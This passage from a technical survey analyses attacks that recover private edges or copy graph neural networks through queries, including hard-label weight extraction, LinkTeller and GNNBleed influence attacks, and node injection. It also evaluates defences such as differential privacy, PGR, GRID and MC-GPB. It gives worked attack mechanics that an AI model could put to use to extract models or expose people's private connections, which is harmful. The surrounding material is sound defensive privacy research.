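The choice of architecture can matter as much as the graph. On Texas, hidden vectors score 35.3 with the GCN and 75.7 with GPR-GNN, but on Citeseer they score 76.0 with the GCN and 51.2 with GPR-GNN. The largest difference is on USA, where class probabilities score 82.6 with the GCN and 27.5 with GPR-GNN, even though 70% of the edges join airports of the same class.

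Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPR-GNN's class probabilities generally leak less. But the scores of exactly 50.0 on Cora, Citeseer and AIDS are suspicious. GPR-GNN classifies 79.4% of Cora correctly, and scoring node pairs there by whether their true labels match gives 81.5, so its predictions should reveal many edges. A scoring problem that leaves nearly all pairs tied would explain the 50.0 better than no leakage would.

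Leakage also depends on how long the model trains. On Cora, the GCN's leakage first rose during training, then fell while accuracy continued to improve. GPR-GNN's leakage rose along with accuracy on Cora, but fell quickly as accuracy rose on Cornell. Two models with similar accuracy could therefore expose their edges to different degrees.

### Why the hard-label attacks struggle on Polblogs and USA

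These results may explain why GE and RL-GraphMI did so poorly on Polblogs and USA. On Cora and Citeseer, the attacker's own features and labels are at least as informative as the model's hidden vectors, so the attacker loses little by not seeing the model's internals. Polblogs and USA have no features, and their labels are less informative than the hidden vectors and class probabilities, which a hard-label attacker can't see. The labels on Polblogs can hold at most 1,490 bits, about 1% of the 138,800 needed to specify its edges (calculated). Neither group of researchers has tested this explanation.

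Most edges in both graphs join nodes of the same class, so heterophily doesn't explain the poor results. Missing features could, but so could other factors. The last two columns of the next table show how far each attack's AUC falls below GraphMI's. All the numbers are calculated from Zhang and colleagues' published figures.

| Dataset | Features | Neighbours per node | Pairs of nodes | GE's shortfall | RL-GraphMI's shortfall |
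|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | yes | 2.8 | 5,532,801 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Cora | yes | 4.0 | 3,665,278 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Brazil | no | 15.8 | 8,515 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| USA | no | 22.9 | 707,455 | 13.9 | 25.4 |
| Polblogs | no | 25.5 | 1,109,305 | 10.3 | 24.7 |

Density, in the sense of neighbours per node, fits the pattern about as well as missing features do. When nodes have many neighbours, each edge contributes less to a GCN's average. An edge between two typical nodes has a weight of about 0.20 on Cora but only 0.04 on Polblogs, so adding or removing it is less likely to change a label. (Density as a share of all pairs doesn't fit, because Brazil has by far the highest share.)

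Graph size could explain why the attacks do better on Brazil than on the other two featureless graphs, since Polblogs has 130 times as many node pairs to search as Brazil. But size alone doesn't explain why the shortfalls on Cora and Citeseer are small.

Two experiments could separate these explanations. One would replace Cora's word features with one-hot IDs, leaving the graph's density and size unchanged, then retrain the model and repeat the attacks. The other would delete most of the links in Polblogs before training and test whether the hard-label attacks then come closer to GraphMI.

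## Other query attacks that recover edges

GraphMI, which uses the model's internals, has its largest lead over the hard-label attacks on graphs without node features. An attacker with only query access could try to close this gap by copying the model and running GraphMI on the copy. Some other attacks get a stronger signal by querying a service that holds the private graph, while others only produce graphs that resemble the training data.

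| Route | What the attacker submits | What comes back | What the attacker recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the model | Invented nodes, features and edges | Predicted labels | A copy of the model, on which to run a white-box attack |
| Query a graph held by the server | Node features, or new nodes and edges | Usually class probabilities | Edges between particular nodes |
| Generate similar graphs | Whole graphs of the same kind as the training data | Predicted labels or hidden vectors | New graphs with similar statistics |

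### Recovering weights from labels

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Graph Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, recovered the parameters of GNNs that return only predicted labels. Their targets had up to 10,660 parameters and classified papers in ogbn-arxiv, a citation network. The copy gave the same label as the original on all 8,171 nodes they checked, and the attack took 48.68 million node queries.

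Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues had already developed an attack of this kind for ordinary neural networks in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. These attacks rely on ReLU switching each hidden unit on for some inputs and off for others. The boundary between two classes is flat except where a unit switches, which makes the boundary bend. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) calls a point on such a bend a dual point.

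Suppose a model has three features and three hidden units, and each unit outputs the value of one feature if that value is positive and zero otherwise. The model predicts class A when the outputs add up to more than 1. The attacker wants to find the third unit's weights, which are (0, 0, 1).

The point (0.5, 0.5, 0) is on the class boundary, and the third unit switches there. The attacker can stay on both the class boundary and the unit's switching boundary only by moving in the direction (1, −1, 0). At another dual point, (1, −0.5, 0), the second unit is off and the direction is (0, 1, 0). The third unit's weights are perpendicular to both directions, so they must be (0, 0, 1), up to length and sign. Li and colleagues solve the larger version of this problem with singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method.

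To find the sign, the attacker compares the distance to the class boundary when the unit is on and when it is off. If the second feature is 0.5 and the third is −0.2, the first must reach 0.5 before the label changes. If the third is +0.2, the first must reach only 0.3. The third feature affects the distance only when it is positive, so the unit's weight is positive. In a real network, other units make this comparison less clear. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) notes that an earlier method combined results from 100 to 1,000 points to recover signs.

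The attacker doesn't need the length, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves every prediction unchanged. Li and colleagues prove that these unknown factors cancel at the output layer.

### Two nodes per query

Message passing makes a GNN harder to copy because each node's label also depends on its neighbours' features. Li and colleagues limit this dependence by submitting just two nodes at a time, in a fixed order. A GCN averages the features of two connected nodes, so half of any change to one node's features reaches the first hidden layer.

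The service therefore has to accept a graph from the caller, as it does for GE and RL-GraphMI, but the graph can be tiny and needs no fractional edges. The service also has to accept invented features that the attacker can change by very small amounts. A service for Cora could reject these, because Cora's word features are all 0 or 1.

Copying the weights takes far more queries than GE's 10,000, but each GE query on Cora returns 2,708 labels. That makes 27 million labels for GE, or 54 million counting both queries per direction, and 733 million for RL-GraphMI (calculated from the published query counts). Copying the weights therefore does not obviously require more labels than attacking the edges directly. However, a GCN for Cora with 16 hidden units has about twice as many weights as Li and colleagues' largest target, so copying it could more than double the number of queries.

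Sending two nodes at a time would also be slow. At a tenth of a second per request, 24 to 49 million requests would take four to eight weeks, depending on whether a two-node request counts as one node query or two (calculated). An attacker could save time by packing many separate pairs into one graph, if the service allowed it.

### Same labels, different hidden vectors

A copy that always predicts the right label is not quite enough for GraphMI, because GraphMI's cross-entropy and its gradient depend on the class probabilities. Multiplying all the class scores by 10 changes no labels but makes these probabilities much more extreme. In the toy example with no edges, node 2's probability of class A would fall from 0.38 to 0.007. The attacker would therefore have to choose a scale for the scores.

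The unknown scale of each hidden unit also affects GraphMI's auto-encoder, which scores pairs by the inner products of their hidden vectors. In the earlier toy example, nodes 1 and 2 had the hidden vector (0.5, 0.25), nodes 3 and 4 had (0, 1), and the auto-encoder ranked both true edges first. Doubling the copy's second hidden unit and halving that unit's outgoing weights leaves the predictions identical but changes the vectors to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 2). The true edge 1–2 now scores 0.5 while all four wrong pairs score 1, so the AUC falls from 1 to 0.5.

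An attacker could rescale each hidden unit to a standard size before computing the scores, but that might not restore the original ranking. The auto-encoder provided much of GraphMI's accuracy in the ablation, so a changed ranking could matter in practice.

### Training a substitute instead

Training a new model to imitate the target's labels takes far fewer resources. StealGNN, the attack in *Unveiling the Secrets without Data* (Zhuang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), does this without any real graphs. A generator turns random noise into node features and edges, the attacker submits the resulting graph to the target, and a substitute GNN learns to predict the labels the target returns.

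The generator learns to produce graphs on which the substitute makes mistakes. In the most accurate version, the attacker trains two substitutes at once and rewards the generator for graphs on which they disagree. When their labels differ, the target's label will correct at least one of them. Zhuang and colleagues used 100 queries of 250 nodes each, or 25,000 labels.

They measured fidelity, the share of nodes on which the substitute and the target predict the same label. The table gives their results, in percent, when both models are GCNs.

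| Graphs used for the queries | Cora | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|
| Real training data | 92.8 | 85.9 |
| Random graphs | 81.8 | 68.6 |
| Generated nodes without edges between them | 93.4 | 81.2 |
| Generated nodes with learned edges | 93.8 | 80.8 |

The substitute does about as well when the generated graphs have no edges between nodes. It can then learn how the target handles features and use its own GCN layers to combine neighbours. This makes the attack easier, but a substitute can therefore reach high fidelity without any training data on how the target responds to an edge.

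Other tests found weaker results. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) reports 75–82% fidelity for the strongest attacks on ogbn-arxiv. In *Dagger*, Song, Jia and Palanisamy (2026) found that StealGNN's predictions collapsed when it used generated graphs, so they gave it real nodes instead. With 135 of Cora's nodes and only the edges among them, StealGNN reached 29.6% fidelity against a GCN. Their own attack, Dagger, reached 73.7% with the same nodes.

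### What an inexact copy would lose

Zhuang and colleagues describe copied models as a foundation for privacy attacks, and *Dagger* makes a similar point. But neither paper uses a copy to recover edges, and no one appears to have published a test of the full attack, which would copy a model through hard-label queries and then use the copy to reconstruct the graph.

An approximate copy would probably be least accurate on the nodes where an edge attacker most needs accuracy. *Dagger* separately measures fidelity on boundary nodes, where the target's two highest class probabilities differ by less than 0.2. On Cora, Dagger's fidelity drops from 73.7% to 32.9% on these nodes. An added or missing edge is also most likely to change the labels of these nodes. A white-box attack on the copy would compute exact gradients of the copy, not of the target.

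The copy could also lose any information about individual edges that the target's weights contain. It can learn that papers about similar subjects belong to the same class without reproducing the small effect that one citation had on the weights. The problem is greater on Polblogs and USA, because every node has its own ID and its own row in the first weight matrix. Invented features would not be enough, so the attacker would have to query each ID often enough to copy its row.

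Cora would be a poor dataset for testing the full chain. MC-GRA scored well there even against a GCN that misclassified most nodes, so an attack on a bad copy could reach a high AUC from features and labels alone. Polblogs or USA would be better. GraphMI on the original weights could serve as an upper comparison, and a model trained on rewired edges as a lower one.

### Measuring influence on a graph the server holds

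If the server holds the private graph, an attacker can infer edges from the model's responses to queries instead of from its weights. LinkTeller, the 2021 attack by Wu and colleagues, changes one node's features and checks which other nodes' class probabilities change. If two nodes share an edge, the GNN passes information between them, so changing one node's features should affect the other's probabilities.

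Suppose the server holds the toy graph with edges 1–2 and 3–4. The attacker submits all the features, then submits them again with node 1's first feature raised from 1 to 1.1. Node 2's probability of class A rises from 0.562 to 0.574, and the probabilities of nodes 3 and 4 don't change. Raising node 3's second feature by the same amount moves node 4's probability of class B from 0.731 to 0.741. This reveals the edge 3–4, which an attacker could not detect using GraphMI's gradient.

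A two-layer GCN also passes information between nodes two steps apart. If the server held the path 1–2–3–4, a change to node 1 would affect node 3's class scores 40% as much as it affects node 2's, although no edge joins nodes 1 and 3. LinkTeller therefore ranks all pairs by influence and keeps the top ones, using the attacker's estimate of the graph's density to decide how many. Wu and colleagues found that a wrong estimate reduced accuracy only slightly.

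This uses queries far more efficiently than GE. Measuring every pair takes one query with the original features and one more per node with that node's features changed, for a total of 2,709 queries on Cora (calculated). The attacker doesn't need to know the architecture or have a similar graph to practice on. But *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* points out that LinkTeller makes two strong assumptions: the server knows all the edges among the nodes of interest, and the attacker can query the same nodes repeatedly.

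### Adding nodes to someone else's graph

LinkTeller also assumes that the attacker can change any node's features and see its prediction. In *GNNBleed*, Song, Kabir and Mehnaz (2023) consider an attacker who sees predictions only for nodes they control, but can add new nodes and connect them to others. In their example, a healthcare provider wants to know which other providers a patient sees. It could add a new patient, create an edge by booking them an appointment with another provider, and observe the model's predictions for the new patient.

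The attacker changes the features of their own nodes and uses the resulting changes in predictions to infer how far apart two other nodes are. One version uses the size of the change, since influence usually weakens with distance. The other uses its distribution across classes, because messages tend to affect nearby nodes in similar ways. For each target node, the attacker ranks the possible neighbours and uses an estimate of the target's degree to decide how many to accept.

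Song, Kabir and Mehnaz report that GNNBleed reaches an F1 score of at least 0.8 on graphs that don't otherwise change during the attack. (F1 combines precision with the share of true edges found, and 1 is perfect.) If other users keep changing the graph, it still reaches F1 scores of up to 0.8, while earlier methods fall to about 0.2.

Like Mattos and colleagues, they object to testing on randomly chosen unconnected pairs, because most are easy to reject. Telling a real neighbour from a node two steps away is much harder, which matters especially for influence attacks because both nodes respond to the same change.

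### Complete recovery of 100-node graphs

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks*, extended attacks on single edges to whole subgraphs. Their attacker scores every pair of nodes and joins the highest-scoring pairs until the graph has the correct number of edges, which the attacker already knows. The target was a two-layer GCN that returned class probabilities, and the attacker could query it without limit. For each dataset, Fu and colleagues attacked five subgraphs of 100 nodes.

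Two of their attacks adapt the approach of He and colleagues, who compared nodes' class probabilities. One ranks pairs of nodes by how similar their probabilities are, and the other uses a trained classifier. Their third attack ranks pairs by influence.

The measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both the real and the reconstructed graph divided by the number in either. If both graphs have the same number of edges, a Jaccard similarity of $J$ means the attacker found a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of the real edges. The table gives the published Jaccard scores in percent, with this calculated fraction in brackets.

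| Dataset | Similar probabilities | Trained classifier | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 28.1 (44%) | 25.5 (41%) | 100 (100%) |
| LastFM | 25.0 (40%) | 25.1 (40%) | 100 (100%) |
| Emory | 17.6 (30%) | 16.5 (28%) | 100 (100%) |

The influence attack recovered every edge with no errors. Even the similarity attacks got about two in five edges right on Cora. These results count definite edges, which Zhang and colleagues did not report for GE or RL-GraphMI.

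Finding edges in small subgraphs is easier than finding them in the whole graph. A connected graph of 100 nodes has at least 99 edges among 4,950 pairs, a density of at least 2%, compared with 0.15% for all of Cora (calculated). An attack that finds 44% of the edges in such a subgraph would face many more wrong pairs in the full graph.

The influence attack may also need more access than Fu and colleagues' threat model describes. They list only queries, node features and the number of edges, but they take their influence score from an infiltration attack. *GRID* (2025) describes that kind of attack as one where the attacker injects a new node and a link into the graph. An attacker who can only query existing nodes could not do this.

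### If the server returns only labels

Hiding the probabilities removes most of the signal from small changes. In the LinkTeller example, node 2's probability of class A moved from 0.562 to 0.574, but its label stayed A, so an attacker who saw only labels would have learned nothing from that query.

The attacker could respond by making much larger changes. Suppose the server holds the path 1–2–3–4 and the attacker keeps raising node 1's first feature, which starts at 1. Node 2 switches from class B to class A when the feature reaches 1.62, node 3 switches at 6.2, and node 4 never switches. The attacker could therefore rank possible neighbours by how large a change is needed to switch their labels, much as the adversarial attacks in an earlier section measure the distance to a label change.

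One query would test a given change on every other node, so trying 20 sizes of change for each node would take about 54,000 queries on Cora (calculated). The ranking would be imperfect, because a node's label can stay the same either because the node is far from the changed one or because its original prediction was very confident. The service would also have to accept feature values far outside the normal range. No one appears to have published a label-only version of LinkTeller or GNNBleed, so it isn't clear how well this would work on a real graph.

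The attack would not work if callers could specify only a node's ID, because each node would then have one fixed label and repeating a query would reveal nothing new. For Cora, the attacker would get at most the 7,600 bits that one set of labels can hold, however many queries they sent.

Attacks that compare nodes' outputs lose much less accuracy when the service hides the probabilities. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* tests a label-only attack that combines the predicted labels of two nodes and passes them to a classifier trained on a similar graph. The attack's accuracy fell by at most 5.8% on two datasets, DBLP and Pubmed, and changed only slightly on the other four. The paper attributes this to homophily, which makes labels informative on their own. It also found that the highest probability was usually much larger than the rest, so the full list usually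 adds little.

Despite these results, labels may reveal much less than probabilities in some attacks. A classifier given only two nodes' predicted labels has to give the same score to every pair with the same combination of labels, whether or not an edge joins them. Zhang and colleagues' attacker also knows every node's true label, so the predicted labels would add little to such a comparison.

### Generating graphs that look similar

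In *Rethinking Generative Reconstruction Attacks against Graph Neural Network Models* (June 2026), Keji and Dibbo write that Zhang and colleagues' attacks need extremely many queries and that estimating gradients from an error rate adds noise. Both criticisms are consistent with the published query counts and the gradient estimates calculated earlier for Cora.

Keji and Dibbo's own attacks instead target a model that classifies whole graphs, such as molecules. They split each dataset in half, trained the target on one half and gave the attacker the other. The attacker submits these graphs, receives either a predicted label or the model's hidden vector for each, and uses the results to train the generator and the second network that evaluates it. If the attacker submits each graph once, this takes about 2,000 queries (calculated) for NCI1, which has 4,110 molecules. They also tested a version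 that uses half as many queries.

The experiments compared the attacks with a variational auto-encoder, an older type of generator, but did not include new runs of GE or RL-GraphMI. On NCI1, the label-based attack did clearly better. At the middle of three noise settings, it reduced three measures of the difference between real and generated graphs by 48%, 31% and 50%. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. On PROTEINS at the highest noise setting, for example, the older generator scored better on two of the four measures, and the scores varied so much between graphs that many of the differences could be due to chance.

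The attacker also starts with hundreds or thousands of real graphs from the same source as the private ones. A generator trained on those graphs alone, without access to the target model, might produce equally realistic graphs. Keji and Dibbo don't report testing this, so their scores don't show how much of the similarity comes from the target model.

Like GraphMI's graph-level scores, the four measures compare statistics or overall structure, and none checks whether a particular private edge is correct. Even a perfect score would not show that an attack had recovered the private edges, which is what Zhang and colleagues study. Similar graphs could be enough for an attacker who wants realistic molecules to train their own model, but not for one who wants to know whether two particular people are connected.

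## Defences and what they cost

An operator can try to protect private edges by changing what the model returns, how it trains, which graph it trains on or which queries it accepts. None of these changes removes what the attacker already knows. On Cora, predicting edges from feature similarity alone gives an AUC of 80.3, so an attacker who does worse than that by querying the model can use the features instead.

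### Returning only labels

An operator who returns only the predicted class keeps the model's accuracy, but callers lose the scores they might use to rank suspicious accounts or spot doubtful predictions. This defence does not protect against GE and RL-GraphMI, which never use the scores.

Returning only labels looks better as a defence against membership inference, where an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. In an early test on GNNs, it cut the attack's accuracy from 0.767 to 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5. Models often give higher confidence scores on records they were trained on, and returning only labels hides those scores.

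Later attacks regained some of the loss. The attack in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Node-Level Graph Neural Networks* (Conti, Li and colleagues, 2022) reached about 60% accuracy on most datasets. The one in *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Dai and Lu, 2025) reached up to 82.5% on models that classify whole graphs. It repeatedly makes slight changes to a graph's features and counts how often the predicted label stays the same, because labels tend to be more stable for training data.

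We can infer little about edges from these results. Zhang and colleagues' attacker already knows that every node was in the training graph and wants to know which nodes are connected. An attacker could learn from a model that a person was in the data without learning who any of their friends are.

### Training with noisy gradients

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much one record can affect a model. A training method $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $S$,

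$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger privacy. At $\epsilon=1$, one record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. At $\epsilon=10$, the factor is about 22,000.

DP-SGD is the usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee. At each step of gradient descent, it computes a separate gradient for each training record, shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. Zhang and colleagues trained GCNs on Cora this way, with $\delta=10^{-5}$, and ran all three of their attacks.

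| $\epsilon$ | Model accuracy | GraphMI AUC | GE AUC | RL-GraphMI AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| No noise | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

At $\epsilon=10$, the model loses two points of accuracy and the hard-label attacks lose five or six points of AUC. Both attacks then score below feature similarity, so an attacker would do better using feature similarity alone, without querying the model.

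The accuracy loss at $\epsilon=1$ is hard to justify. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* reports an accuracy of 0.559 for a network that ignores Cora's edges. The training setups differ, but an operator willing to accept 0.48 could probably do better by training on features alone, and that model's weights would contain no information about the edges beyond what the features and labels already reveal.

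### Why protecting records does not protect edges

DP-SGD scales its noise to hide one record's gradient. In a table of unrelated patients, removing one patient removes one gradient and leaves the others unchanged, so the sum of the gradients changes by at most the clipping limit, $C$.

In a GNN, one edge can affect many gradients. In the toy graph with edges 1–2 and 3–4, adding 2–3 changes the vectors of nodes 2 and 3. It also reduces the weight of their existing edges, which changes the outputs of nodes 1 and 4. If all four nodes have training labels, all four gradients change. Each can change by up to $2C$ if it reverses direction, so the sum could change by up to $8C$. Noise meant to hide a change of $C$ gives a much weaker guarantee against a change of $8C$.

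An edge attached to a well-connected node can affect far more than four gradients. An edge-level guarantee would require bounding this effect and adding enough noise to cover it. Zhang and colleagues define their guarantee for "one record" but don't say whether a record is a node or an edge, so their values of $\epsilon$ are better read as noise settings than as privacy guarantees for individual edges.

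Edge-level differential privacy (DP) compares two graphs that differ in one edge. Node-level DP is harder to achieve because the graphs differ in all the edges of one node, and a popular node may have thousands.

With edge-level DP and $\delta=0$, an attacker's odds that a given edge exists can rise by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. A random pair of nodes in Cora has a 0.15% chance of being connected. After seeing the model, the attacker's estimate could be at most 0.4% at $\epsilon=1$ but 62% at $\epsilon=7$ (calculated from Cora's density), so $\epsilon=7$ is a weak guarantee on a sparse graph.

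### Changing the graph before training

Zhang and colleagues also tried hiding real edges by altering the training graph:

- **Rewiring** goes through the existing edges and, with probability $p$, deletes each one and connects one of its ends to another node.
- **Adding edges** puts false edges between nodes with similar features.
- **Random flipping** goes through every pair of nodes. With probability $1-p$ it leaves the pair alone, and with probability $p$ it decides by a coin toss whether the pair has an edge.

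Adding edges worked best, reducing GraphMI's AUC to 0.60 with a model accuracy of 0.64. At the same AUC, DP-SGD had an accuracy of 0.48. False edges between similar papers do less harm because these papers often belong to the same class. Rewiring did poorly, probably because it connects papers on unrelated subjects.

AUC is a bad measure of how well false edges hide real ones, though. Suppose the operator adds 5,429 false edges to Cora and an attacker recovers the altered graph perfectly. Half of the recovered edges would be false, but AUC would stay above 0.999 (calculated) because a random sample of 5,429 non-edges would include only about eight of the added edges. The fall to 0.60 must come from something else, such as a very large number of added edges or a model that learned less from the real edges. Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of edges they added.

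Random flipping is the only one of the three that comes with an edge-level guarantee, which is

$$\epsilon=\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{p}-1\right).$$

If the operator resamples 10% of the pairs by coin toss, half of those keep their original value, so 5% of all pairs change and $\epsilon$ is $\ln 19$, or about 2.94. Cora would lose about 271 of its 5,429 real edges and gain about 183,000 false ones. The average paper would go from 4 neighbours to 139, and only 2.7% of the edges in the altered graph would be real (calculated). A GCN averaging over these neighbours would learn very little from the citations.

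To keep the number of false edges to about 5,400, the same as the number of real ones, the operator could resample only 0.3% of the pairs, which raises $\epsilon$ to about 6.5. Cora is so sparse that even a tiny chance of flipping each non-edge creates many false edges.

### The same guarantee with very different leakage

Fu and colleagues tested six edge-level DP methods, all at $\epsilon=7$, against their attacks on 100-node subgraphs. The table gives the results for a GCN on Cora, with all figures as percentages. Leakage is the Jaccard similarity between the real and recovered edges. The last row is Private Graph Reconstruction (PGR), Fu and colleagues' own defence, which has no DP guarantee.

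| Defence | Where the noise goes | Leakage, similar probabilities | Leakage, influence | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.1 | 100 | 83.4 |
| EdgeRand | Flips random pairs | 25.5 | 96.2 | 74.0 |
| LapEdge | Adjacency matrix | 26.1 | 72.2 | 61.6 |
| Eclipse | A simplified, low-rank adjacency matrix | 18.6 | 29.5 | 72.5 |
| LPGNet | Counts of each node's links to clusters | 24.7 | 17.1 | 70.1 |
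| PrivGraph | Edges within and between communities | 2.9 | 13.4 | 43.9 |
| GAP | Sums of neighbours' vectors | 4.6 | 1.5 | 59.5 |
| PGR | No noise; replaces all edges | 3.0 | 0.8 | 83.4 |

The DP methods all have an $\epsilon$ of 7, but leakage to the influence attack ranges from 1.5% to 96.2%. An $\epsilon$ this large rules out very little, so the actual protection depends on how each method uses its noise.

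Fu and colleagues attribute EdgeRand's poor result to the noise often leaving the ranking of pairs unchanged. The small subgraphs probably matter too. At $\epsilon=7$, random flipping adds about 3,300 false edges to the full Cora graph but only four or five to the 4,950 pairs in a 100-node subgraph (calculated). An attacker who recovered the altered subgraph perfectly would therefore get nearly all the real edges, whereas on the full graph more than a third of the recovered edges would be false.

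GAP leaks the least of the six but loses 24 points of accuracy, which leaves it at 59%. Cora has seven classes, so this is much better than random guessing, although Fu and colleagues describe it as close to random guessing between two classes. The model may still be little better than one that ignores the edges.

### Training on a graph with no real edges

PGR builds a synthetic graph that contains none of the private edges and trains the released model on that. It works like this:

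1. Train an ordinary GNN on the private graph and record its predicted labels for the unlabelled nodes.
2. Start a new graph with the same nodes and no edges.
3. Take one training step on the new graph, then calculate how adding each possible edge would change the loss on the recorded labels.
4. Rule out every pair that has an edge in the private graph, and add the remaining edge that lowers the loss most.
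5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the new graph has the chosen number of edges.

The synthetic graph can be much smaller than the original. On Citeseer, a synthetic graph with 30% as many edges gave similar accuracy, and on Emory, a dense social network, 3% was enough. Fu and colleagues state in their introduction that accuracy fell by at most 0.1%, but their results include a loss of 0.87% for GraphSAGE on Emory. Both figures are far below the accuracy loss from the DP methods.

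The near-zero leakage score confirms that PGR replaced the private edges, but it doesn't show that the synthetic graph reveals nothing about them. The protected model runs on the synthetic graph, so an influence attack recovers synthetic edges. Because the two graphs share no edges, even a perfect attack would recover a graph whose Jaccard similarity with the private one is exactly zero. Some information about the private edges could still leak, since PGR chose the synthetic edges to reproduce the predictions of a model trained on the private graph.

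Fu and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how PGR works. This attacker recovers a graph, assumes that its edges are synthetic, rules those pairs out and attacks again. Leakage rose by at most 0.4 percentage points. This test is weak on a sparse graph, because even if the synthetic graph has as many edges as Cora, the attacker rules out only 0.15% of the pairs. A stronger attacker might train on public graphs to learn how synthetic edges relate to real ones.

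A more informative test used single pairs of papers from Cora, 500 connected and 500 unconnected. PGR reduced the accuracy of an attack based on similar probabilities from 84.9% to 66.1%, and that of an influence attack from 100% to 49.7%. The first attack still did better than guessing (50%), as one would expect if papers in the same subfield still get similar predictions.

PGR alone also does not satisfy edge-level DP, because any two nodes linked in the synthetic graph are certain not to share a real edge. Fu and colleagues offer a variant, DP-PGR, that satisfies it by building on one of the DP methods.

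### Disguising neighbours in the output

*GRID* adds noise to the class probabilities without changing training. On Cora, connected nodes have an average cosine similarity of 0.94 between their probabilities, compared with 0.63 for unconnected nodes. GRID reduces the similarity of connected nodes to about that of nodes three steps apart. It doesn't reduce the similarity as far as possible, because an attacker could then look for pairs that were suspiciously different.

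The noise GRID adds must leave each node's top class unchanged, keep the probabilities adding up to one and change them by no more than 0.4 in total. GRID adds it only to a set of core nodes, chosen so that nearly every edge has at least one end in the set. On Pubmed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes, GRID used 3,201 core nodes and took just under two hours to run, compared with 12.5 hours for adding noise to every node.

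Against attacks based on similar probabilities, GRID lowered AUC on Cora from 93–96 to 68–73 with no loss of model accuracy. It also lowered LinkTeller's AUC from 83.6 to 61.0. An attacker who knew the three-step rule and trained for it reached an AUC of 79.3, compared with 70.4 for the same attack without that knowledge. The paper presents this result as evidence of robustness because precision fell below 60%, but the attacker's ranking improved.

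GRID cannot protect against GE or RL-GraphMI. It never changes the predicted label, so a service that returns only labels gives the same answers with or without it.

### Penalising hidden vectors that reveal edges

MC-GPB, the defence that Zhou and colleagues pair with their MC-GRA attack, changes the training loss to

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\sum_{\ell}\beta_p^{(\ell)}\,d\big(\hat{A}^{(\ell)},A\big)+\sum_{\ell}\beta_c^{(\ell)}\,d\big(H^{(\ell)},H^{(\ell+1)}\big).$$

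Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy, $H^{(\ell)}$ is the set of hidden vectors in layer $\ell$, and $\hat{A}^{(\ell)}$ is the graph an attacker would guess from their inner products. The function $d$ measures similarity, so the middle term penalises hidden vectors that reveal the real edges. The last term discourages each layer from passing on too much detail to the next. Training also drops random edges at every step. MC-GPB+ adds a further penalty for revealing edges between nodes of different classes.

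There is a limit to what any such method can achieve. Zhou and colleagues prove that if hidden vectors keep everything the edges say about the labels, then

$$I(A;H\mid X)\ge I(A;Y\mid X).$$

The vectors must carry at least as much information about the edges as the labels do, once the features are known. A model can go below this minimum only by giving up some useful information. The theorem describes an ideal model, and real GNNs with 70–85% accuracy fall well short of that ideal.

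Zhou and colleagues report that the defence reduces accuracy only slightly and weakens their own white-box attack, though some leakage remains. But on heterophilous graphs it may have the opposite of the intended effect. The table shows how well a GCN's hidden vectors rank real edges, as AUC in percent. The last two columns are calculated, assuming that the attacker reverses the ranking whenever that helps.

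| Dataset | Undefended | Defended | Undefended, best direction | Defended, best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 85.0 | 71.6 | 85.0 | 71.6 |
| Cora | 76.6 | 70.6 | 76.6 | 70.6 |
| Citeseer | 76.0 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 75.0 |
| Wisconsin | 57.4 | 37.2 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| Cornell | 34.6 | 25.2 | 65.4 | 74.8 |
| Texas | 35.3 | 15.6 | 64.7 | 84.4 |

On the Texas dataset, Zhou and colleagues count the fall in the attack's AUC from 35.3 to 15.6 as a 56% reduction in leakage. But an attacker who knows that linked pages usually belong to different classes could reverse the ranking and score 84.4, about 20 points more than the same reversal would score without the defence. A safer penalty would aim for an AUC of 50, equivalent to random guessing.

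Zhou and colleagues present MC-GPB as an empirical defence with no formal guarantee. They also note that its main penalty covers only attacks based on similar vectors, so a trained edge predictor might find information the penalty does not cover.

### Which attackers the tests covered

Only the defences in Zhang and colleagues' paper have been up against hard-label reconstruction, and only on Cora.

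| Defence | Attacker in the tests | Tested against hard-label reconstruction? |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, rewiring, adding edges, flipping | GraphMI, GE and RL-GraphMI | Yes |
| Six edge-level DP methods, PGR | Sees class probabilities for a graph held by the server | No |
| GRID | Sees class probabilities for a graph held by the server | No, and it leaves labels unchanged |
| MC-GPB and MC-GPB+ | Has the model's weights | No |

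PGR and MC-GPB+ change the model's weights, so they could affect GE and RL-GraphMI. A useful test would be to run both attacks on Polblogs or USA, where the attacker has no node features.

### Limits on queries

An operator can also restrict the interface without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest detecting adversarial queries but leave this to future work. No one appears to have tested any of the following limits against their attacks.

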